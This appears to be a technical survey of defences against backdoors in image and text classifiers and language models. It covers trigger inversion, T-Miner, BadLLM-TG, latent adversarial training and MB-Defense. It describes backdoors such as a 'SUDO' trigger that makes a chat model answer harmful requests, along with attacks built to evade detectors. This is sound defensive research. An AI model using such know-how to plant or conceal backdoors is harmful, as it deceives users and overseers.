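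These results show that trigger inversion can work on pretrained models with an open list of classes. They provide less evidence about UNICORN and BTI-DBF, because InverTune has no learned representation and no network that generates varied samples. InverTune also used 50,000 ImageNet images for the search, far more than UNICORN's ten per class, and its experiments did not include larger CLIP models such as ViT-L/14.

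### Does a recovered trigger have to match the attacker's?

A recovered trigger can be used to remove a backdoor even if it does not look like the attacker's. WaNet's trigger is a warp, which InverTune's mask and pattern cannot reproduce, but tuning on the recovered pattern still reduced WaNet's attack success rate from 96.18% to 0.09%.

However, tuning the model on a perturbation that fools it may not remove the backdoor. When Sun and colleagues skipped the second step and tuned on the perturbation from the first, the attack still succeeded 53.21% of the time on average, compared with 0.13% after tuning on recovered triggers. Some of these perturbations rarely led to the target class, which could explain their poor results. But the one for BadCLIP made the model assign nearly all images to that class, and the attack's success rate was still 54.33% after tuning. This perturbation affected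 the prediction as strongly as a trigger would, so it probably used different features from the real trigger.

The available measurements of feature similarity do not predict repair well, although similarity is a plausible requirement. For Blend, BTI-DBF's samples were slightly closer to the attacker's when it did not separate clean features (a distance of 1.53 instead of 1.79), but the repair was worse. *Isolate Trigger*, however, reports that more accurate recovery goes with better repair. It also shows that in face recognition, Neural Cleanse tends to draw the target person's face instead of the trigger. Training on such images could teach the model to ignore features it needs.

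Abad and colleagues tested the question more directly by retraining models on alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, those triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time for patch, Blend and WaNet backdoors. But these were again perturbations for single images, and they did not run the same search on models without backdoors, so ordinary adversarial examples could account for much of the success. The reported results also do not show how retraining affected the attacker's original trigger.

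A close match to the attacker's trigger matters more if the defender cleans suspicious inputs instead of repairing the model, because cleaning has to remove that trigger from each image. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF recovered a patch well but produced a very different pattern for Blend, and cleaned the Blend images poorly. Xu and colleagues had reported only 1.00% attack success after cleaning Blend images on CIFAR-10, so the result seems to depend on the setup.

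Attackers can also make an approximate match to the trigger less useful. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes an attack called BELT, which trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore inexact versions. A defender may then find triggers that exploit the model's natural weaknesses and train on them without affecting the planted backdoor.

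## T-Miner and BadLLM-TG: generating triggers for text classifiers

The image methods search by making small adjustments, which isn't possible with words. A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each token in a table. BERT, a language model that many text classifiers are built on, has 30,522 tokens in its table. No token lies halfway between "film" and "movie", so gradient descent cannot move gradually from one to the other.

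A search can adjust the vectors directly, but it then tends to stop at a vector that matches no token. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model trains only on vectors from the table, so its behaviour on other vectors is largely undefined. Many meaningless vectors therefore fool it.

The other difficulty is that changing a text can change its meaning. A photograph of a fish still shows a fish after a small change in colour, but adding "not" to a film review can reverse it. Training on the changed review with its old label would then teach the model a mistake. Paraphrasing is risky too. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) tested a language model that they had trained only on clean film reviews. It classified 96.12%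 of reviews correctly when they contained a rare trigger word, but only 78.99% after a program had rewritten them in an unusual sentence structure. This model had no backdoor, so the rewriting itself must have obscured or changed the meaning of many reviews.

### Searching for real tokens

DBS, which Shen and colleagues developed, deals with the first difficulty. It is one of the two programs that Tao and colleagues used to find natural text triggers by pushing weighted averages of word vectors towards single words. DBS calculates the weight of each token $j$ from an adjustable score $w_j$:

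$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

where $\lambda$ is called the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 2 their weights are 0.62 and 0.38, which is a mixture of both. At a temperature of 0.2 the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, which is almost exactly the first token.

A low temperature forces the search to choose real tokens but makes it more likely to get stuck on tokens that do not work. DBS starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the current mixture fools the model. If the loss is too high at the next check, DBS raises the temperature again and adds random noise to the scores.

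Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to repair 20 backdoored sentiment classifiers. Attack success fell from 98.0% to 5.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.2%. However, DBS keeps only the best trigger for each class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a gradient-free search that returns several triggers. The search ranks all single tokens by how well they work, keeps the best few, tries adding a token to each, and repeats until longer triggers bring little improvement.

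### How T-Miner generates triggers

A generator can also learn to rewrite whole texts. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) adapts an encoder and decoder designed for style transfer, such as turning a negative review into a positive one while keeping most of its words. Here the "style" is the class that the subject model assigns. The decoder receives the desired class along with the encoder's features.

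T-Miner needs no real text. Its training samples are strings of 15 words drawn at random from the subject model's vocabulary. The encoder and decoder first learn to reproduce 100,000 of these strings. They then train on 5,000 more, which the subject model has labelled, to minimise

$$L = L_R + 0.5\,L_C + 0.03\,L_{div}$$

- The reconstruction loss $L_R$ is small if the output repeats the input, so it limits how many words the generator changes.
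- The classification loss $L_C$ is small if the subject model assigns the output to the target class. To let gradients through, the decoder passes on its probabilities for all words at each position instead of choosing one word.
- The diversity loss $L_{div}$ is the entropy of the changes within a batch. It is small if the generator makes the same change to every text.

Despite its name, T-Miner's diversity loss penalises variety. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the minus sign from the entropy formula, which would reward variety, but the text makes the intention clear.) T-Miner is meant to find evidence of one planted phrase, and a change that works on every text is more likely to contain that phrase than one tailored to a single text. MESA instead rewards its generators for producing many different patches, because its samples are used for retraining, where variety helps.

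In one published example, the generator received random words and changed the part reading "government wishywashy crippled all redundant" to "government analytical screenplay all accurate". "Screenplay" is the trigger in the paper's main illustration of a backdoored film-review classifier.

After training, T-Miner runs 1,000 random texts through the generator and collects the words the generator adds. It also tries the decoder's five most probable alternatives for each added word. It then inserts each resulting phrase into 200 random texts and discards phrases that move fewer than 60% of the texts to the target class.

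The remaining phrases may still be natural triggers, so T-Miner compares their activations in the subject model's last hidden layer with those of 1,000 random phrases that the model also assigns to the target class. If the activations for any generated phrase lie far from all the clusters, T-Miner reports a backdoor. It does not repair the model. Azizi and colleagues suggest discarding the model or removing the backdoor with another method.

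### How well T-Miner detects backdoors

The main test used 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for five tasks, including sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection and news classification. The triggers were phrases of one to four words, and poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data. T-Miner detected all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three clean ones, so it classified 99.4% of the models correctly. The paper gives 98.75%, apparently because it divides the three errors by 240 instead of 480.

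In a test on 50 backdoored models, T-Miner missed 16 without the diversity loss and none with it. The three false alarms were restaurant-review classifiers for which T-Miner had found phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect". The word "delicious" appears in 20% of the positive training reviews, so the classifiers had probably learned to rely on it. These phrases resemble the natural triggers made of words of praise in the 2022 study.

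T-Miner is much better at detecting a backdoor than at recovering the whole trigger. It found at least one trigger word in every backdoored model, but it recovered the complete trigger for only 16 of the 60 two-word triggers, two of the 60 three-word triggers, and none of the 60 four-word triggers. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it recovered only "stuffed", in the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful". That phrase still moved 98% of random texts to the target class. Azizi and colleagues did not test whether retraining on such partial phrases would remove the original trigger.

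Azizi and colleagues also tried several attacks designed to evade T-Miner. The most successful built its triggers from very common words, and T-Miner missed 25 of the 150 models backdoored this way. It flagged the other 125, but in 63 of them it had found no trigger word and flagged the model because of some other phrase. T-Miner also wrongly flagged 16 of 40 clean spam filters that random changes could already mislead.

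T-Miner's results did not carry over to larger models. Shen and colleagues tested it on sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI competition, roughly half of which had backdoors. Its accuracy was 50% to 52%, no better than guessing, compared with about 95% for their own method, DBS. T-Miner also took about 15 times as long per model. The TrojAI classifiers were transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The only transformer in T-Miner's own tests was very small, with two attention heads and 32 numbers per word. Shen and colleagues' comparison may favour their own method, but unfavourable settings alone are unlikely to explain accuracy so close to chance.

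### BadLLM-TG: a language model as the generator

T-Miner must train its generator from scratch on meaningless text. A large language model can already write fluent sentences and follow instructions such as "rewrite this in the style of the Bible". *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one, Llama-3.3-70B, to generate triggers. The paper assumes that the defender has received a poisoned training set and does not know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger is or which class is the target.

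The defender first trains a BERT classifier on the poisoned data. This classifier, the subject model, acquires the backdoor, and its behaviour during training reveals the target class. The method for finding it comes from an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *BadWindtunnel*. A trigger is easier to learn than the meaning of a text, so the model becomes confident about poisoned examples sooner. The measure of this is called "confidence variance", although it is a difference and not a variance in the statistical sense:

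$$\Delta c = c(1)-c(0)$$

Here $c(0)$ and $c(1)$ are the model's highest class probability for a text before and after one pass through the training data. If that probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95, $\Delta c$ is 0.40. The defender takes the 5% of texts with the largest increases and treats their most common label as the target class.

The language model then reads texts with that label, some of which contain the trigger, and proposes a pattern they might share. It applies this pattern to texts from the other classes, which should all be clean because every poisoned example carries the target label. The subject model classifies the altered texts, and the language model receives the results and revises its instructions. This repeats until the process meets a stopping condition.

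Zhang and colleagues call the process reinforcement learning, but the language model's weights never change. Only its prompt $p$ does. The paper defines the reward for a prompt as

$$\mathcal{R}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(G(x;p)),\,y_t)\big]$$

where $G(x;p)$ is the text $x$ after the language model has altered it, $f$ is the subject model and $y_t$ is the target class. The next prompt is then supposed to be the one that maximises $\mathcal{R}$. This is the wrong way round, because maximising the loss for the target class would select patterns that keep texts out of that class. The method works only if the defender minimises $\mathcal{R}$ or puts a minus sign in front of it, and an earlier equation in the same paper does minimise this loss.

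### Recovering the trigger "cf"

A published example shows the process for a film-review classifier whose trigger is the meaningless token "cf". In the first round, the language model receives two texts with the target label: "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one" and a clean review. It outputs that an abbreviation like "cf" seems to be a shared trait.

In the second round, the subject model receives a review that begins "tackles the difficult subject of grief and loss" and returns the numbers 2.528 and −2.87. Zhang and colleagues describe the feedback as a loss, but a cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so these must be the model's raw scores for the two classes. If the second score belongs to the target class, that class has a probability of

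$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2.528+2.87}}\approx 0.0045$$

and the loss is −ln 0.0045, or about 5.4. In the third round, the language model puts "cf" at the start of the same review. The scores change to −2.701 and 3.044, the target probability rises to about 0.997, and the loss falls to about 0.003. Under the printed formula, the review without "cf" would earn the higher reward.

The whole exchange took only 3,607 tokens, but the language model did not have to search the vocabulary as DBS does, because the trigger was in the first text it received. The later rounds only confirmed the guess. The example is therefore closer to finding suspicious features in a data set than to recovering a trigger from a finished model.

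### Retraining and its labels

In the last step, the language model applies the final pattern to the whole training set, and the defender trains the classifier on the original and altered texts. As in DECK, the aim is to make the trigger appear with every class, so that it no longer predicts the target.

Zhang and colleagues say that the altered texts carry their ground-truth labels. But the defender has only the labels in the poisoned data set and does not know which are wrong. If the attacker had changed the labels of 20 of 100 texts, the enlarged set would contain 120 texts with the trigger, 40 of them with the wrong label.

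This may not have affected the experiments. *BadWindtunnel* describes attackers who choose texts that already belong to the target class, so all labels stay correct. The two papers report identical figures for the undefended models on one data set, so they probably used the same poisoned data. If an attacker does change labels, the method might need an extra step to remove or relabel suspicious texts.

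### Results on three data sets

The main experiment uses datasets of film reviews (SST-2), social-media posts that may contain hate speech (HSOL) and news articles in four categories (AG News). Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, using the four main kinds of text trigger on each dataset. They compared BadLLM-TG with four other defences. The two strongest were MuScleLoRA, which trains the model in a way that favours patterns from clean data, and BadActs, which pulls unusual internal activations back into their normal range.

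| Data set and trigger | Attack success before | After BadLLM-TG | After the best other defence | Clean accuracy, before and after BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 95.92% | 14.76% | 17.96% (MuScleLoRA) | 91.49%, 91.09% |
| SST-2, sentence | 99.23% | 0.86% | 34.50% (MuScleLoRA) | 91.58%, 88.24% |
| SST-2, style | 70.11% | 25.13% | 37.11% (MuScleLoRA) | 91.42%, 88.96% |
| SST-2, structure | 94.56% | 14.36% | 30.61% (MuScleLoRA) | 90.55%, 70.26% |
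| HSOL, word | 99.01% | 18.52% | 0.30% (BadActs) | 89.52%, 90.75% |
| HSOL, sentence | 99.99% | 7.78% | 11.93% (MuScleLoRA) | 91.59%, 89.54% |
| HSOL, style | 85.47% | 11.25% | 18.19% (MuScleLoRA) | 89.08%, 89.54% |
| HSOL, structure | 98.27% | 29.14% | 0.80% (MuScleLoRA) | 90.28%, 89.54% |
| AG News, word | 83.55% | 10.25% | 2.03% (MuScleLoRA) | 93.97%, 93.04% |
| AG News, sentence | 100.00% | 6.12% | 72.95% (BadActs) | 94.32%, 93.86% |
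| AG News, style | 99.83% | 19.64% | 3.10% (MuScleLoRA) | 94.24%, 88.96% |
| AG News, structure | 93.55% | 13.63% | 57.24% (BadActs) | 94.26%, 89.61% |

On average, BadLLM-TG reduced attack success from 93.29% to 14.29%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. The abstract reports a 76.2% reduction in attack success, but these averages give a reduction of 79.0 percentage points, or 84.7% in relative terms.

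Most of BadLLM-TG's lead over MuScleLoRA comes from the sentence and structure triggers on AG News, where MuScleLoRA left attack success above 97%. This is true whether MuScleLoRA's average is the 27.98% reported in the paper or the 29.55% calculated from its twelve results. Without those two triggers on AG News, the averages are 15.2% for BadLLM-TG and 15.7% for MuScleLoRA. BadLLM-TG's real advantage is that it never failed completely, as its worst result was 29.14%.

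Another reason for caution about the HSOL rows is that some of the repaired models may be labelling almost all clean text "not hateful". BadLLM-TG's clean accuracy is exactly 89.54% in three of the four rows, and MuScleLoRA and BadActs also reach exactly this figure in some tests. In the version of HSOL that *BadWindtunnel* describes, 6,206 of 7,071 training texts are not hateful, so a classifier that always answered "not hateful" would score close to 90%. Such models would be seriously damaged despite their high accuracy. If "hateful" was the target class, they would also show low attack success without having learned to ignore the trigger.

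The sentence-structure attack on SST-2 did the most obvious harm, lowering clean accuracy by 20 points, from 90.55% to 70.26%, in a task where guessing would score about 50%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this drop and state that the method preserves the model's usefulness. The language model's paraphrases may have changed the sentiment of some reviews. Training on them with their old labels would then make the classifier less accurate on ordinary reviews too. This is plausible because Chapagain and colleagues measured a 17-point drop for a clean model on restructured film reviews, although a different program produced those paraphrases.

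Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, and the table shows by how many percentage points attack success rose each time. The figures for the complete method match the HSOL rows of the main results.

| Part removed | Word | Sentence | Structure | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target class | +10.39 | +61.91 | +28.29 | +84.14 |
| Repeated revision of the prompt | +20.42 | +92.22 | +68.07 | +50.33 |
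| Feedback from the subject model | +7.81 | +58.34 | +70.55 | +44.34 |

Feedback matters little for word triggers, probably because the language model can spot an odd token such as "cf" by reading the text. It matters much more for the other triggers. Without revision, attack success for the sentence trigger returned to 100%. Removing feedback lowered clean accuracy by 37.22 points for the structure trigger, although the paper states that the three parts do not significantly affect clean accuracy.

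### What each defender needs

The methods assume defenders with different resources, so their results are not directly comparable. T-Miner needs the finished model and its vocabulary but no data. DBS needs the model and, in its detection tests, 20 clean texts. BadLLM-TG needs the poisoned training set and the means to run a 70-billion-parameter language model, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a classifier whose training data is secret.

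It also needs enough poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 10% to 40% on SST-2 and concluded that the rate does not affect the method's effectiveness, though clean accuracy fell as the rate rose. They did not test lower rates, which an attacker would probably prefer. At 0.1%, the language model might read a thousand texts, none containing the trigger, and the top 5% by confidence variance would be mostly clean. *BadWindtunnel* acknowledges that its signal weakens when clean data vastly outnumbers poisoned data.

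A defender who does have the poisoned data can use *BadWindtunnel*, which needs no generator. It uses confidence variance to estimate which examples are poisoned, then trains the model away from their labels. Across the same twelve combinations of data set and trigger, it averages 9.8% attack success and 90.8% clean accuracy, both better than BadLLM-TG's. The BadLLM-TG paper, which came later, does not include *BadWindtunnel* in its comparison. BadLLM-TG did better only against style triggers, where attack success was 11% to 25%, compared with about 32% for *BadWindtunnel*.

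That exception makes sense because DBS can find only fixed strings of tokens, whereas a language model can be prompted with a description of a whole style of writing. Triggers based on style may become more common. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the trigger is that ChatGPT has rewritten the text, with no particular word or grammatical template. This attack succeeded 97.35% of the time on average across five data sets. A defender's language model might be able to imitate this trigger, but the BadLLM-TG experiments do not include this attack.

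### Other generated text triggers in 2025 and 2026

A poisoned language model can also serve as its own trigger generator. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, studied chat and coding models instead of classifiers. One of their models answered harmful requests whenever the word "SUDO" appeared. They asked the model to guess its own trigger, added each guess to ten harmful requests and measured how often the original poisoned model complied. The reward for a guess $s$ was

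$$R(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{ASR}(s)+R_{ASR}(s)\,R_{length}(s)\big)$$

where $R_{ASR}$ is the share of requests on which the guess worked and $R_{length}$ is higher for shorter guesses. This reward points in the right direction, and a short guess that never works earns nothing. Unlike in BadLLM-TG, the reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

At first the model proposed phrases from the request itself, such as "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, which scored 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975. The researchers then retrained the poisoned model on requests containing the five best guesses, paired with safe answers. This reduced attack success from 79.39% to 4.74%, while using triggers from a gradient-based token search reduced it only to 73.87%. As with BadLLM-TG, the defender needs the poisoned training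 data, and must also know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

Chapagain and colleagues address how a defender should train on triggers it already has. Many methods, including the repair step of DBS, raise the loss for the target label on texts that contain a trigger. This lowers the target's score and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability, regardless of which class is correct. For example, a sports article with a trigger might have probabilities of 0.90 for "business" (the target), 0.07 for "world" and 0.03 for "sports". Raising the loss increases the score for "world" more than twice as fast as the score for "sports", so the trigger may send articles to a new wrong class. Training with correct labels avoids this because it raises only the score for "sports".

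Their own method, TICU, first looks for clusters of suspicious training texts and extracts words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in them. It inserts these into clean texts as triggers and trains the model to produce the same prediction and similar internal features with and without the trigger. Like MESA, TICU samples from a distribution of possible triggers, but it estimates that distribution by counting instead of training a generator.

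After repair, BERT still assigned 5% to 12% of texts from other classes to the target class when the trigger was a word or phrase, and 20% to 48% when it was a sentence structure. Some of the sentence-structure errors probably come from the paraphrasing and not from the backdoor, since even clean models misclassify many restructured texts. The experiments include no test in which the defender knows exactly which training texts are poisoned, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from poor estimates of the trigger.

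## Adversarial training without a trigger search

In most of the defences described so far, much of the effort goes into searching for a trigger. Other methods skip that search and train with small distortions of the image, changes to the model's internal activations, or triggers that the defender supplies. Their results help to show how much a trigger generator adds.

### Composite adversarial training

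Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data can stop a classifier from learning a backdoor. The poisoned images keep the attacker's labels because the defender does not know which images are poisoned. Adversarial training cannot correct those labels, but it can make the trigger a less reliable clue to the target class.

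The usual form of adversarial training, which limits the change to each pixel, worked badly against patches. With a 3 × 3 checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success was still 100% at a limit of 12/255 (12 of the 255 brightness levels), although clean accuracy had already fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, attack success was close to zero, but accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial distortion, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, worked much better, reducing attack success to 3.03% with an accuracy of 84.21%.

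Against Blend, by contrast, spatial distortion alone left the attack success rate at about 80%, while pixel changes of up to 4/255 reduced it to 4.56%.

Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial distortion breaks up the pattern of a patch. They limit the distortion to 0.025, which is 0.4 of a pixel on a 32-pixel image if coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as in common image software. A shift of this size turns neighbouring checkerboard values of 0 and 255 into 102 and 153 but hardly changes a clear sky.

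They do not explain why small pixel changes stop Blend, but one reason is probably that its trigger is weak. A change of two brightness levels is negligible next to a checkerboard that changes pixels by up to 255, but Blend with a mask value of 0.1 changes each pixel by at most about 25 levels, and usually by much less. Small changes to all 3,072 colour values can therefore imitate or weaken a noticeable part of the Blend trigger.

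Composite adversarial training combines spatial distortion of up to 0.025 with pixel changes of up to 2/255. The table shows attack success for a ResNet-18 classifier, with 0.5% to 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before and after | CIFAR-100, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 checkerboard | 100.00%, 2.60% | 99.72%, 1.61% |
| Patch, 2 × 2 checkerboard | 100.00%, 1.83% | 99.65%, 0.57% |
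| Patch, 2 × 2 random | 98.54%, 1.40% | 96.45%, 0.46% |
| Label-consistent | 88.64%, 0.18% | 98.71%, 0.04% |
| Blend, cartoon | 98.47%, 3.74% | 94.45%, 6.69% |
| Blend, random noise | 100.00%, 5.48% | 99.91%, 22.88% |
| WaNet | 95.04%, 1.82% | 96.03%, 5.94% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.41%, 81.60% | 75.89%, 56.18% |

All seven attacks on CIFAR-10 ended with success rates below 6%, but the model's error rate on clean images more than tripled, from 5.6% to 18.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by almost 20 points. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, NAD left an average attack success rate of 7.77% with 88.20% accuracy, so a defender who has the clean data NAD needs might reasonably prefer it.

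Gao and colleagues also tried an attack designed to survive adversarial training, and its success rate never exceeded 2.79%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack reached only 48.68% even against ordinary training. The test also used pixel changes of up to 8/255 rather than the composite method.

### Latent adversarial training

DECK alters an image's features and then decodes them into a new image. Latent adversarial training leaves out the decoding. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part $f$, which turns an input into hidden activations, and a second part $g$, which turns those activations into an output. They then solve

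$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of both parts. This is the min–max problem of adversarial training with the perturbation $\delta_i$ added to the activations instead of the pixels. The method also keeps each perturbed activation within the range that occurs in the current batch of clean examples. Because activations are continuous numbers, the search works for text as well as images, without having to choose real words.

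Every change to an input produces some change in the activations, so a search over activations can find the effects of triggers that the defender has not thought of. It can also waste effort, because many activation patterns correspond to no possible input.

The researchers planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, four triggered by 64 × 64 patches and four by features that already occur in some photographs. They then trained the model for one pass over clean data, perturbing the activations just before the final pooling layer. They plotted the best available combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy on triggered images, and measured the area under the curve. Perturbing activations improved this area 68% more than perturbing pixels did for patches, but only 1.5% more for triggers based on existing features. Pixel perturbations are also a fairly weak baseline for patches, since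 Gao and colleagues found that small pixel changes do little against them.

The text results are weaker. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the improvement was 1.0% greater than with perturbations of the word vectors. Each of the eight "trojans" in that test was one mislabelled text repeated 250 times, so the model had memorised single examples instead of learning a trigger that works on many inputs.

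In the chat model Llama-2-7B, keywords triggered nonsense responses. Latent perturbations removed this behaviour better than word-vector perturbations with one training dataset but worse with another. Some settings strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues also report that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret.

### Later versions of latent training

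A defender may have a rough idea of the harmful behaviour without knowing the trigger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use this knowledge to choose perturbations that make a harmful response $\tilde{y}_i$ more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

They then trained the model to prefer a harmless response despite the perturbation. They tested this on five language models that another team had trained to give harmful answers when a keyword appeared. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

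With the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the score was −10.10 before repair, −4.34 after ordinary preference training and 2.52 when that training included latent perturbations. The trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" was harder to remove. The score with it rose from −4.59 to 0.00, but the repaired model scored 3.95 without it, so the trigger still had an effect.

Unlike a trigger, these perturbations are different for every input. *BEEAR* (2024) starts from the observation that triggers shift a language model's internal representations in a fairly uniform direction, and trains against a shared shift of this kind. For image classifiers, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, calculate the smallest shared shift exactly. Let $\hat{x}_i$ be the features of image $i$ just before the final layer, and let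 $w_k$ be the weights that this layer uses to score class $k$. Leaving out constant bias terms, the shift for class $k$ is

$$s_k=\arg\min_s\ \tfrac12\|s\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i+s)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k$$

As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small shift suggests that $k$ is the target class. The defender then trains the model to classify inputs correctly despite that shift. In a CIFAR-10 model, the calculated shift correlated strongly with the change the real trigger caused.

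*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that earlier versions usually aim each perturbation at one harmful response and so cover a narrow range of behaviour. It proposes finding several perturbations at once and rewarding them for producing different behaviours. This is similar in purpose to MESA's entropy term, but the paper addresses harmful prompts rather than planted triggers.

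### What is lost without a readable trigger

Latent training avoids two sources of error in DECK: a decoder that cannot generate some triggers and a transformation layer that cannot represent them. Its main disadvantage is that a person cannot check by eye whether a change to the activations is small enough to leave the correct label unchanged, the way they can check whether a generated image still shows a fish.

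A defender also learns less about the attack. A recovered patch or phrase can help a defender find poisoned training examples, block suspicious inputs or test another model from the same supplier. A defender can identify the target class from the shift that Iwahana and colleagues calculate, but not what an attacker would add to the image.

### MB-Defense: planting triggers in order to remove them

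If the defender plants a backdoor, its trigger is known and needs no search. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, use this idea to protect language models during instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow written requests. Their method, MB-Defense, has two stages:

1. The defender adds four rare tokens, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", to the training data. Each appears in 1% of the examples and is paired with a fixed string of random words as the response. The model learns these backdoors along with any that an attacker has planted.
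2. The defender takes 128 clean examples, inserts the defensive triggers and trains the model to give the normal responses.

Kim and Lee expect the two sets of backdoors to merge in the first stage, so that the second removes both. The loss for the second stage is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

where $x_d$ is the request $x$ with a defensive trigger, $y$ is the normal response and $y_d$ is the planted one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The cross-entropy term CE preserves normal behaviour.

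The printed formula probably lacks a logarithm around the ratio. If the normal response has a probability of 0.01 and the planted one 0.5, the ratio is 0.02 and the penalty before weighting is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. The penalty therefore hardly changes as the planted response becomes even more likely, and does little to correct the model. With a logarithm, the penalty would be 3.93.

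The experiments used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker poisoned 20% of the data to make the model rude or unhelpful when a request contained the token "cf", a fixed sentence, a rare sentence structure or GPT-4o's writing style. GPT-4o judged the responses to 218 test requests. MB-Defense reduced attack success to below 4% in all 32 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour. Before the defence, attack success on Llama2-7B was between 83.5% and 96.3%. The method also worked when the trigger was a natural phrase, "As my personal assistant,", at the start of a request.

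Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of normal requests correctly after clean training, but 76.6% to 88.9% after poisoned training with MB-Defense. The attack itself caused part of this drop.

The defence's effectiveness depends heavily on the number of defensive triggers. When the attacker's goal was to make Qwen3-1.7B respond rudely, two or four defensive triggers kept attack success below 2%, but with six it rose to between 38.5% and 97.2%. The token "cf" succeeded 7.3% of the time without any defence and 78.9% of the time with six defensive triggers. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to respond abnormally to anything unusual. A defender who does not know the attack has no obvious way to choose a safe number of triggers.

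### Evidence that backdoors merge

Kim and Lee tested whether the backdoors merge by comparing how attacker and defender triggers changed the model's internal activations. They measured the share of one change that lies in the two main directions of the other. This share averaged 25% for rude responses and 37% for refusals, compared with at most about 0.1% for random directions.

However, random directions are a weak baseline. In the test with rude responses, the harmless token "zxfv" overlapped with the effect of "cf" slightly more than the defensive triggers did (46.5% versus 42.6%). For attacks that rewrite the request, defensive triggers overlapped more than harmless paraphrases did. The evidence for merging is therefore stronger for rewritten requests than for inserted tokens.

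*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested more directly whether removing one backdoor also removes others. The study trained six language models, each with eight backdoors, to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French, while training on clean text alone removed neither.

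Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when other kinds were removed. Each trigger consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that format. The training might not stop an attacker who uses a different format.

MB-Defense has to begin during instruction tuning, but related methods can start later. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes planting known backdoors in a model that is already poisoned and then overwriting them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) offers versions for use during training and for a finished model.

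### Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning

TICU, the method of Chapagain and colleagues, trains a text classifier to ignore triggers that it estimates from suspicious training texts. It therefore needs the poisoned data, as BadLLM-TG does, although in principle the defender could supply any distribution of triggers. For a clean text $x$ and its triggered version $x^t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+D\big(f(x),f(x^t)\big)+0.1\big(1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big)+0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

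Here $f$ gives the class probabilities and $h$ the hidden features. $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$. In one Qwen2 model, a trigger token moved 9.33% of other news articles to the target class with this term and 40.93% without it.

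The divergence limits how much a trigger can change the model's predictions. If the divergence is at most 0.02 in one direction, the trigger can't change any class probability by more than 0.1. This bound holds only for the texts and triggers on which the model achieves that divergence, and it isn't guaranteed for triggers missing from the distribution.

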